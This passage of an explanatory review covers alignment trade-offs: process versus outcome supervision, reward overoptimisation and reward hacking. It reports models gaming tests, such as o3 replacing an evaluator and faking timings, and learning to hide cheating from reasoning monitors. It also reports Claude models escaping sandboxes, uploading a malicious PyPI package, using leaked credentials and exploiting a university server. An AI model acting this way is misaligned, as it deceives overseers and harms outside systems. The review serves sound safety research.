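By this standard, ordinary training of chatbots on human ratings is close to MONA, because people usually rate one response at a time and training optimises that rating alone. The difference matters more when developers train agents to act over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise against MONA for current agents, partly because better monitoring can probably still catch most hacking. They make an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves only resistant bacteria.

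In an online discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how MONA would apply to an agent that uses a computer. He worried that the agent would learn actions that impressed its judges without accomplishing anything. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, expected many mistakes to correct themselves. For example, if an agent was booking a restaurant and its overseer carelessly approved a click on the menu, the best next action would be to go back, which the overseer would probably approve. The agent might be inefficient but still useful. Shah recommended steps of perhaps 100 basic actions, such as clicks, and letting the overseer see the immediate result of each step. He didn't say how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

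Byrnes asked whether MONA was the form of process-based supervision that he had criticised in 2023, and Shah said it was the same idea. So Byrnes's argument about auditors who can't tell useful proposals from ones that merely sound useful applies directly to MONA. The experiments hardly test that argument, because rating a test case for a short program doesn't require following a long project, and nothing in a loan application depends on knowledge that only the agent has.

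The experiments do provide some evidence that an agent can become better than its overseer. When another participant in the discussion asked why developers shouldn't just let the overseer choose the actions, the reply was that true reward rose during training in both language-model tasks. In the loan task, the agent and the overseer started as the same model, so the trained agent did better than the overseer would have done in its place. But part of the agent's feedback came from the correct loan labels, which the overseer didn't supply.

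Lindner expected the same to happen in research. He often recognises an excellent proposal that he wouldn't have come up with, so he thought his feedback could train an agent to be a better researcher than he is. Better researchers could train an even better agent. He didn't expect this to match the best possible results of outcome-based training, but thought it might be enough to automate research on AI alignment.

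Farquhar and colleagues concede that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with MONA. Filan thought the move was a less serious problem than it seemed, because Lee Sedol and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it, even if they didn't understand why it was best. He thought some of the opening moves that later Go programs discovered were better examples of the problem. People often can't see why such a move works until they have played it out for about ten moves, in a game of around 200. An overseer who could explore a few continuations before approving a move might therefore accept many strategies that look wrong at first.

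Lindner said his team had hoped to test MONA in more realistic settings, but had found it too difficult at the time to train language models over many steps. By mid-2025 he thought this would be much easier. Heath's later experiments used only the grid. Filan proposed measuring how much performance approval training loses in Go, where the true reward is known, by training a program with approval from a player of strong amateur strength. If the program stayed close to that level, that would suggest approval training sacrifices most of what a program can learn from outcomes. If it approached AlphaGo's level, people's ability to judge strategies they couldn't have invented would matter much more than their limited foresight.

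## Measurements of the trade-off in language models

Filan's proposed experiment would measure how much approval training reduces performance in a game where everyone agrees who has won. The closest equivalent for language models is research comparing two ways of training on math problems, scoring every step of a solution and scoring only the answer. Other researchers have measured how true reward changes as a model moves away from its base policy, and how much helpfulness a model loses when training makes it less harmful. These results measure different things, and few of them provide much evidence about freedom of strategy, though they all look like trade-offs between capability and safety.

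### Scoring steps and scoring answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. They counted how often the model's final answer was wrong and, when it was right, had people look for faulty steps in the reasoning. Faulty reasoning behind a right answer is the closest thing here to a safety problem, because checking the final answer doesn't reveal it. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model multiplied 3 by 2, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 again and correctly answered 12.

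To train on answers, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter model write 96 solutions to each problem, then trained it to imitate solutions that reached the right answer. To train on steps, they had it write 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that a reward model rated highest, and continued from there. This reward model was trained on people's labels of individual steps. The method treated each step as a separate episode, so it was close to the myopic training that Farquhar and colleagues later studied.

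| Training | Choice among 96 test solutions | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, then answer-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then step-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

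Step feedback barely reduced the number of correct answers. The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy, and the 3.8 per cent in the last row ranges from 0.5 to 7.1 per cent, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to object. When the models had to give a single answer instead of choosing among 96, the step-trained model was wrong 34.4 per cent of the time and the answer-trained model 31.2 per cent, so step feedback may have slightly reduced accuracy.

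The reward model trained only on whether final answers were right did surprisingly well at judging reasoning steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warned against generalising from this result. In mathematics, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also rewards good reasoning. An assistant, by contrast, may earn better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

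In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for step feedback on harder problems. They collected about 800,000 labels of individual steps and used them to train a reward model based on GPT-4. The model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps at 98 per cent each would score 0.82, and lowering one of those estimates to 30 per cent would reduce the score to 0.25. On recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on steps picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for one trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. Its lead on the main test set grew as it chose from more candidates.

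Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax". But they never trained the model that wrote the solutions against either reward model. They measured how well a reward model chooses among solutions that were not optimized for its score, and a generator that learns to exploit the reward model is a much harder test.

The people labelling steps also had help that an overseer of new work wouldn't have. Uesato and colleagues' annotators saw a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues' saw the correct final answer. Lightman and colleagues also told labellers to reject any step containing a computation they couldn't easily verify, so labellers could mark a valid but surprising leap as a mistake. Exam problems seldom need such leaps, which may partly explain why the restriction hurt performance so little.

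In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training an early version of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mainly on whether final answers were right. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. The team also tried step scoring but listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. It found that general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, that judging whether a step is correct is difficult, and that a learned step scorer is prone to reward hacking and needs repeated retraining. The team still thought such scorers were good at ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested, so the two results don't conflict.

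DeepSeek's early model also mixed languages in its reasoning, and a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. This resembles the legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game, though DeepSeek's loss was smaller.

As late as 2026, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* described learned step scorers as open to gaming and hard to inspect, and proposed replacing them with checks written as code. It also reviews work by other researchers who train step scorers with formal verification tools. A formal checker accepts any valid step, however strange it looks to a person, so this approach could preserve a good deal of flexibility in mathematics and programming.

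For agents that act in the world, the same review describes a different approach, in which researchers estimate the value of each action from its eventual outcome. This gives more frequent feedback, but it can bring back reward hacking, as MONA can when approval depends on outcomes. The name "process reward model" can hide this reliance on outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that developers can build a model that scores steps without collecting any feedback on steps.

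### When more optimisation makes things worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as a system optimises an imperfect score more strongly. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on preference labels generated by this model, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

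Their curves plot true reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n sampling, they found

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The number α describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling. True reward peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where it is α²/4β = 1. The KL divergence there is 4 nats. Since best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching the peak takes about 147 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers lowers true reward to 0.75, and choosing from 24 million lowers it to zero. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell that true reward is falling.

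Tightening the limit on the search gives people less of what they want if the search has not yet reached the peak, and more if it has passed it. The position of the peak depends on the proxy. If a better proxy halved β, the peak would move to d = 4 and its height would double. In the experiments, β fell steadily as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

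A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it didn't over-optimise sooner, since both reached their peaks at nearly the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't increase the true reward available at any given distance. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, dividing a training run into k stages and training a new reward model for each would add βd log k to the final true reward. They didn't test this prediction, but it agrees with the later finding that a trained critic stays useful longer than a fixed one.

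The "true" reward in these curves is itself a score from a model that stands in for people. In one example, a language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and the proxy rated its answers. The top-rated answer out of 10 was "A sponge". The top-rated answer out of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which the stand-in scored much lower. But the top-rated answer out of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which the stand-in scored slightly higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues note that their curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people really intend.

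The same pattern appears in direct alignment methods, which train a language model directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of true reward. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers changed the frontier but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

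Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed value with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

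where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The reasoning behind the second term is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N independent normal draws is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average.

If p is 1 in 100, then 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and ten times as many raise that limit by only about 12 per cent, to 4.7. The formula also suggests that the optimisation budget K should grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one mainly exploits the proxy's errors.

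In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true reward closely followed the predicted curve. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, and the relationship held even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well as growth proportional to its square root. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or with full training of a language model.

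This limit is less fundamental than it looks. The model assumes that values are independent, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about similar answers. It also assumes that developers choose all the comparisons without learning from earlier ones. The second assumption did not hold for Lightman and colleagues, who showed labellers the wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highest. In a smaller simulation, each label chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 ordinary ones.

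### Models that learn to convince people

Over-optimisation would be less of a problem if people could detect it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether they can. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and measured true reward using correct answers and full sets of program tests. People experienced in reading comprehension or programming then judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

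For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of the same task and one on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
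|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators chose between two answers and did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

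Training changed both models in ways that nobody had designed the rewards to encourage. The question-answering model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to read but passed simple tests. One of its programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

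Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate and misled people far less, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Anyone relying on approval ratings would therefore have chosen the worse training method. This result is a reason for caution about approval feedback in general. MONA would not help, because each answer is a single step.

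The models were small and the evaluators worked alone under time pressure, so better evaluation might remove much of the effect. Kenton and colleagues' later debate training reduced a similar problem with an AI judge. A method for detecting the deception from inside the model did little better than guessing here, though it had almost perfectly identified flaws deliberately planted in another model's programs.

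### Helpful answers and harmless answers

A larger body of research measures helpfulness against harmlessness. Helpfulness usually means how well an answer does what the user asked, and harmlessness means how reliably the model avoids content such as instructions for a crime. A model that refuses every request is completely harmless by this definition, but it isn't helpful.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) traced part of the conflict to asking people for one overall preference. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so a single ranking has to mix the two judgements. Dai and colleagues had people rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model was trained to give harmful answers costs above zero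 and safe answers costs below zero.

Training seeks the most reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. If J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost plus an adjustable safety margin, the objective is

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λJ_C(θ),

where θ stands for the language model's parameters. The penalty λ rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is safe enough. Developers therefore don't have to guess a fixed exchange rate between the two goals. After three rounds of this training, people rated the language model Alpaca-7B as both more helpful and less harmful than before.

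A limit on average cost can miss rare but severe harm. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the model passes. High-confidence safe RLHF, which Chittepu and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a statistical test on separate data and accepts the model only if its average cost is very likely to be within the limit. This protects against accepting a model because of a lucky sample, but it still relies on an average and on the cost model's ability to recognise harm.

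Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, combined helpfulness and safety in a direct alignment method called BFPO. They ranked answers from best to worst as helpful and safe, unhelpful but safe, unhelpful and harmful, and helpful but harmful. When training compares two answers, the sign and size of the adjustment depend on whether each is safe. The table shows their results for the language model Mistral. DPO and IPO are standard direct alignment methods.

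| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness data | 10.99 | 60.99 |
| DPO on safety data | 4.34 | 76.66 |
| DPO on both | 14.71 | 49.03 |
| IPO on both | 13.15 | 74.09 |
| BFPO on both | 13.33 | 77.16 |

BFPO was more harmless than the model trained only on safety data and about three times as helpful. Only DPO on both kinds of data was more helpful than BFPO, by 1.4 points, and it scored 28 points lower on harmlessness. The trade-off is therefore smaller than the three DPO results alone might suggest. IPO had already achieved most of the improvement over DPO, though, so comparing BFPO only with DPO exaggerates how much Zhang and colleagues added.

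These results provide little evidence about flexibility in finding strategies. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 20 out of 100 harmless requests because they contain alarming words, and better training reduces that to 5. The model has become more useful and no less safe, but only because it sorts requests more accurately. It may answer the extra 15 in ordinary ways. Its trainers already knew which requests it should answer and could recognise a good answer.

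Freedom of strategy concerns how a system does a task after accepting it. Neither AlphaGo's move 37 nor the bookkeeping agent's plan to hide its losses involved refusing a request. A model could score perfectly on both helpfulness and harmlessness tests and still be unable to find an original strategy, or be willing to exploit a faulty reward on a task that nobody would think to refuse. Models have made real progress on this frontier, but in recognising harm that people can already identify.

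### The capability cost of automated safety research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader attempt to improve safety without losing capability. Teams of AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, invented methods for training small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each method was allowed about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents saw their scores on several safety tests but never the test questions.

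For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on each test, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The leading method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the original model on a safety test that the agents didn't know about. Improvements from optimising a single test didn't carry over in this way.

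A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow precise instructions. The winning methods mostly preserved knowledge and mathematics, but instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed because the check rejected a method only if the margins of error for its scores before and after training didn't overlap. With 200 questions and a score near 75 per cent, each margin is about 6 points either way, so a drop of less than about 12 points passes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

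Any one of these drops might be chance, but ten out of ten would be a one-in-a-thousand coincidence if the results were independent. Several came from the same model and all used the same questions, so they aren't fully independent, but a real loss of capability still seems likely. That loss may not have been necessary, because the agents got no reward for capability beyond the pass mark and so had every reason to sacrifice as much as the check allowed. Rewarding safety and capability together would show how much of the loss was avoidable.

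Human researchers also found the constraint difficult. Twenty-eight of them proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, and for three of these, no proposal both improved safety and passed the capability check. The best automated method beat the best human proposal in every case, but the comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their proposals.

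Chen and colleagues also ran two searches that accepted only ideas another language model judged unusual. The methods they found did as well as or better than the ordinary ones on the tests that the agents were optimising. In a separate audit, in which an AI invented conversations to provoke bad behaviour, the unusual method for reducing power-seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the unusual method for reducing flattery did worse. Two searches can't establish a pattern, but they come closer than most of these measurements to varying originality itself.

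In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early, only partly aligned version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a method that raised the model's audit score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the model couldn't reach that score just by refusing more.

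### Where better methods helped

The frontier moved most clearly when developers gave the evaluator better information. Larger proxy reward models moved the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments outwards, labels for individual steps improved the choice among mathematical solutions, and judging helpfulness and harmfulness separately removed much of the apparent conflict between them. Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that collecting more of the same feedback moves the frontier slowly.

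Some problems remained. DeepSeek couldn't make step scoring work in large-scale training, the automated researchers' methods reduced instruction-following every time, and Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing without becoming much more accurate. The last problem came from the evaluators, since training on correct answers removed most of it. The automated researchers' methods may have reduced instruction-following only because the scoring allowed it. DeepSeek's problem looks the hardest to solve. Formal checks offer a way around it in mathematics and programming, but in most other work people still have to decide what counts as a good step before they know its outcome.

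## Evidence from production models

DeepSeek's preference for training on final answers proved typical. Developers now build reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, largely by rewarding results. The model attempts a task in a reinforcement learning environment, which is software that sets the task and scores the attempt, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote. Nobody has to approve the model's method, which may include fooling the scoring software.

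### Had safety researchers agreed to avoid outcomes?

In an early public statement of its views on safety, Anthropic called process-oriented learning possibly the most promising way to train safe and transparent systems up to, and somewhat beyond, human level. It hoped that people would still understand an AI's steps, because the AI would have to justify them, and that they could penalize any step towards deception or gathering resources. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI likewise described feedback on steps as inherently safer than feedback on outcomes.

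In a 2025 online discussion, one participant cited these passages as signs of a consensus that had since lost support, mainly because outcome training worked better. Some of the feared problems had also not appeared. Models trained on outcomes still reasoned in fairly readable language, and when they cheated, their reasoning usually showed it. The participant expected developers to breach other safety limits if that improved capability and the danger wasn't immediate.

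Rohin Shah replied that there had never been much of a line against outcome-based training, except perhaps at Anthropic. He recalled that five to ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees favoured process-based training for safety reasons. He said many people at OpenAI had preferred outcome-based training, also for safety reasons, because they didn't want training to put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, similarly remembered that some safety researchers had tried to hold a line but most had not. He still thought such lines were worth defending even if developers end up crossing them. But he had expected purely process-based training to be uncompetitive, and thought that mixing it with outcome-based training would be bad.

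Shah was concerned about outcome training on long tasks whose success is a matter of judgement, and he didn't think developers had settled how to train for those. He had never objected to it on short tasks with verifiable rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current agents.

The preference Shah described at OpenAI complicates the idea that process training is the safe choice. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good gives people a less accurate view of how it reasons. Rewarding only results avoids this problem but reinforces any cheating that the scorer misses.

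### Cheating in released models

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began to see such cheats often in early 2025. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, o3 wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already computed. The program also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly. On another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported a perfect score.

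The frequency of hacking depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggested that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass, though the tasks may also have been harder.

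These figures probably miss some cases. METR looked for suspiciously high scores and had another model read transcripts. On runs by an earlier Claude model, the two methods together found five hacks. The first method found three of the five and the second found four.

The boat in CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what a race was for, so it could hardly have recognised its looping as a cheat. That excuse doesn't cover o3. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR then added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

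| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per row, the differences between rows could easily be due to chance. But hacking stayed common in every row, so clearer instructions were not enough to make o3 behave as people wanted. METR paid its human testers for high scores on similar tasks and knows of only one who cheated in this way, though it notes that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

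METR considered the behaviour fairly benign at the time. The model openly described what it was doing, and the resulting programs usually failed in ways a user would notice.

Hacking remained common in 2026. Rogero, who works at MIRI, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. That model classified 63 per cent of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known answer instead of worked out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same set-up, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of its abilities. Hacking on this scale also makes the benefits of outcome training harder to measure, because a high score may reflect a new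 ability or a new cheat.

More capable models do not always do more reward hacking. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models generally hacked more, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. In a third comparison, more capable models hacked less. Models that behave well on standard tasks may hack on harder versions, so a model's hacking rate depends partly on how difficult the tester makes the tasks.

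### The price of readable reasoning

Developers could leave a model free to search for strategies and detect cheating by reading its chain of thought. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this on OpenAI models doing programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). They found that monitoring the reasoning could work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. The monitor could be a weaker model, as when GPT-4o monitored o3-mini. OpenAI noted that models often stated their plans outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

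METR, an organization outside OpenAI, obtained similar evidence. It wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about hacks, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the reasoning from the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random others. METR's reviewers confirmed that the classifier had picked out genuine examples.

Strongly penalising the model whenever the monitor finds such reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions and go on cheating. Suppose a model cheats on 10 tasks in 100 and the monitor catches 9 of them. After training against the monitor, the model cheats on 4 and the monitor catches only 1. Cheating has fallen by more than half, but undetected cheating has risen from one task to three. A developer who counts only the cases the monitor catches would see a fall from 9 to 1.

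Developers may therefore have to accept more cheating than if they trained against the monitor, in order to keep it useful. METR recommended using a monitor to find exploits and fixing the scoring software instead of punishing the model. This takes more work but leaves every honest strategy available.

Making reasoning easier to monitor can also take more computing power. In a later study, OpenAI found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax", because the developer spends more money for roughly the same capability. The study also found that reinforcement learning at then-current scales did not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor, which counts against the fear that training on outcomes must soon make reasoning opaque.

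One proposal from an online discussion would combine this kind of monitoring with MONA. At each step the model would think privately, with no pressure on its reasoning, and then present an action for approval. A monitor would read the private reasoning to catch single-step hacks, which MONA alone doesn't prevent. The model would still need approval for each step, so the proposal wouldn't recover good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate.

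### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported in November 2025 that as a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. They had given the model information about possible ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its training text, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production environments. Further training on human feedback removed the harmful behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

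*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in the Anthropic study: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training with human feedback, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. A hack then counts as following instructions, and the model seems less likely to generalise from it to other misconduct. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works and that later research has found gaps in it.

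Inoculation prompting is unusual because it doesn't restrict the model's search. It reduces the damage that hacking does elsewhere, but training still rewards hacking, and the people who set the task still don't get what they wanted. It also gives no better reason to believe that training rewards only good behaviour.

Outside researchers had trouble reproducing the spread from hacking to wider misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models learned to hack easily but did not consistently misbehave in other ways. In four runs, Olmo models that had learned about the hacks from invented documents misbehaved in 5.7 to 12.8 per cent of cases, averaged across six tests. Much of this came from one test, on framing a colleague,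 where rates ranged from 15 to 65 per cent. In another version of the experiment, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to hack but misbehaved less than before.

Golechha and colleagues also found that training on the invented documents made two of the four models misbehave more, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not found this effect. So part of the misbehaviour in the replication may come from training on documents about hacks rather than from rewarding the hacks.

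They also found that, with a higher KL penalty, one Olmo model more often hacked without mentioning it in its reasoning. The penalty may have discouraged openly dishonest reasoning more than it discouraged the hack. If so, a measure meant to make training more cautious also made the hacking harder to detect.

OpenAI researchers looked for a similar spread in one of their own models and found no misbehaviour on two of the tests Anthropic had used. But that model had rarely hacked successfully in training, so it had little to generalise from. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports that exploits models learned in flawed environments carried over to other tasks in limited ways. In several cases, the exploits lasted longer when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them from another model. Performance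 on the intended task sometimes improved too, so a developer who tracked only that performance could miss the problem.

### Repairing the environments

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in unusual detail the effort and delays involved in keeping cheating out of Anthropic's production training. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks, and restored them only after repairs. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally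 trained on the model's chain of thought.

This is an alignment tax of delay and staff time, and the model doesn't have to give up any honest strategy. But the repairs were incomplete. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and developers had been adding environments faster than the company could check them.

To see what these efforts might be preventing, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as its large Opus models on 80 real environments that the company knew were open to hacking. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked internal and outside systems to get a better score. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model carried out no unauthorised attacks in the simulations. The trained model behaved well when there was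 no clear grader or when misconduct would not raise its score. It showed no sign of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the task at hand.

This misconduct was narrower than what MacDiarmid's team reported, because the model misbehaved only in pursuit of a higher score. It is also hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests, which often give the model nothing to gain by behaving badly.

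### Persistence on real websites

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. All occurred in security exercises where the model had to obtain a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with a disposable email address and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking,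 and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too. Readable reasoning is weaker evidence than the early studies might suggest, since a model can write clearly and still misdescribe its situation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions before they happen, reliably caught behaviour like that in the incident during tests.

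Anthropic had described milder versions of these faults in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. But the company's pre-release tests did not reveal misconduct as severe as the PyPI attack. In a simulated version of that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

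The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* summarises a further report from October, which covered less serious cases. Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company described most of them as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given.

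In one case that closely resembles the problem of flexibility, a university's public analysis tool returned an error to Mythos Preview. The model found a script on the server that gave access to any file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw that let it run commands, and completed the calculation that way. A scorer that checked only the calculation would have rewarded this. An overseer who had to approve each step might have refused when the model began to exploit the server, leaving the calculation unfinished.

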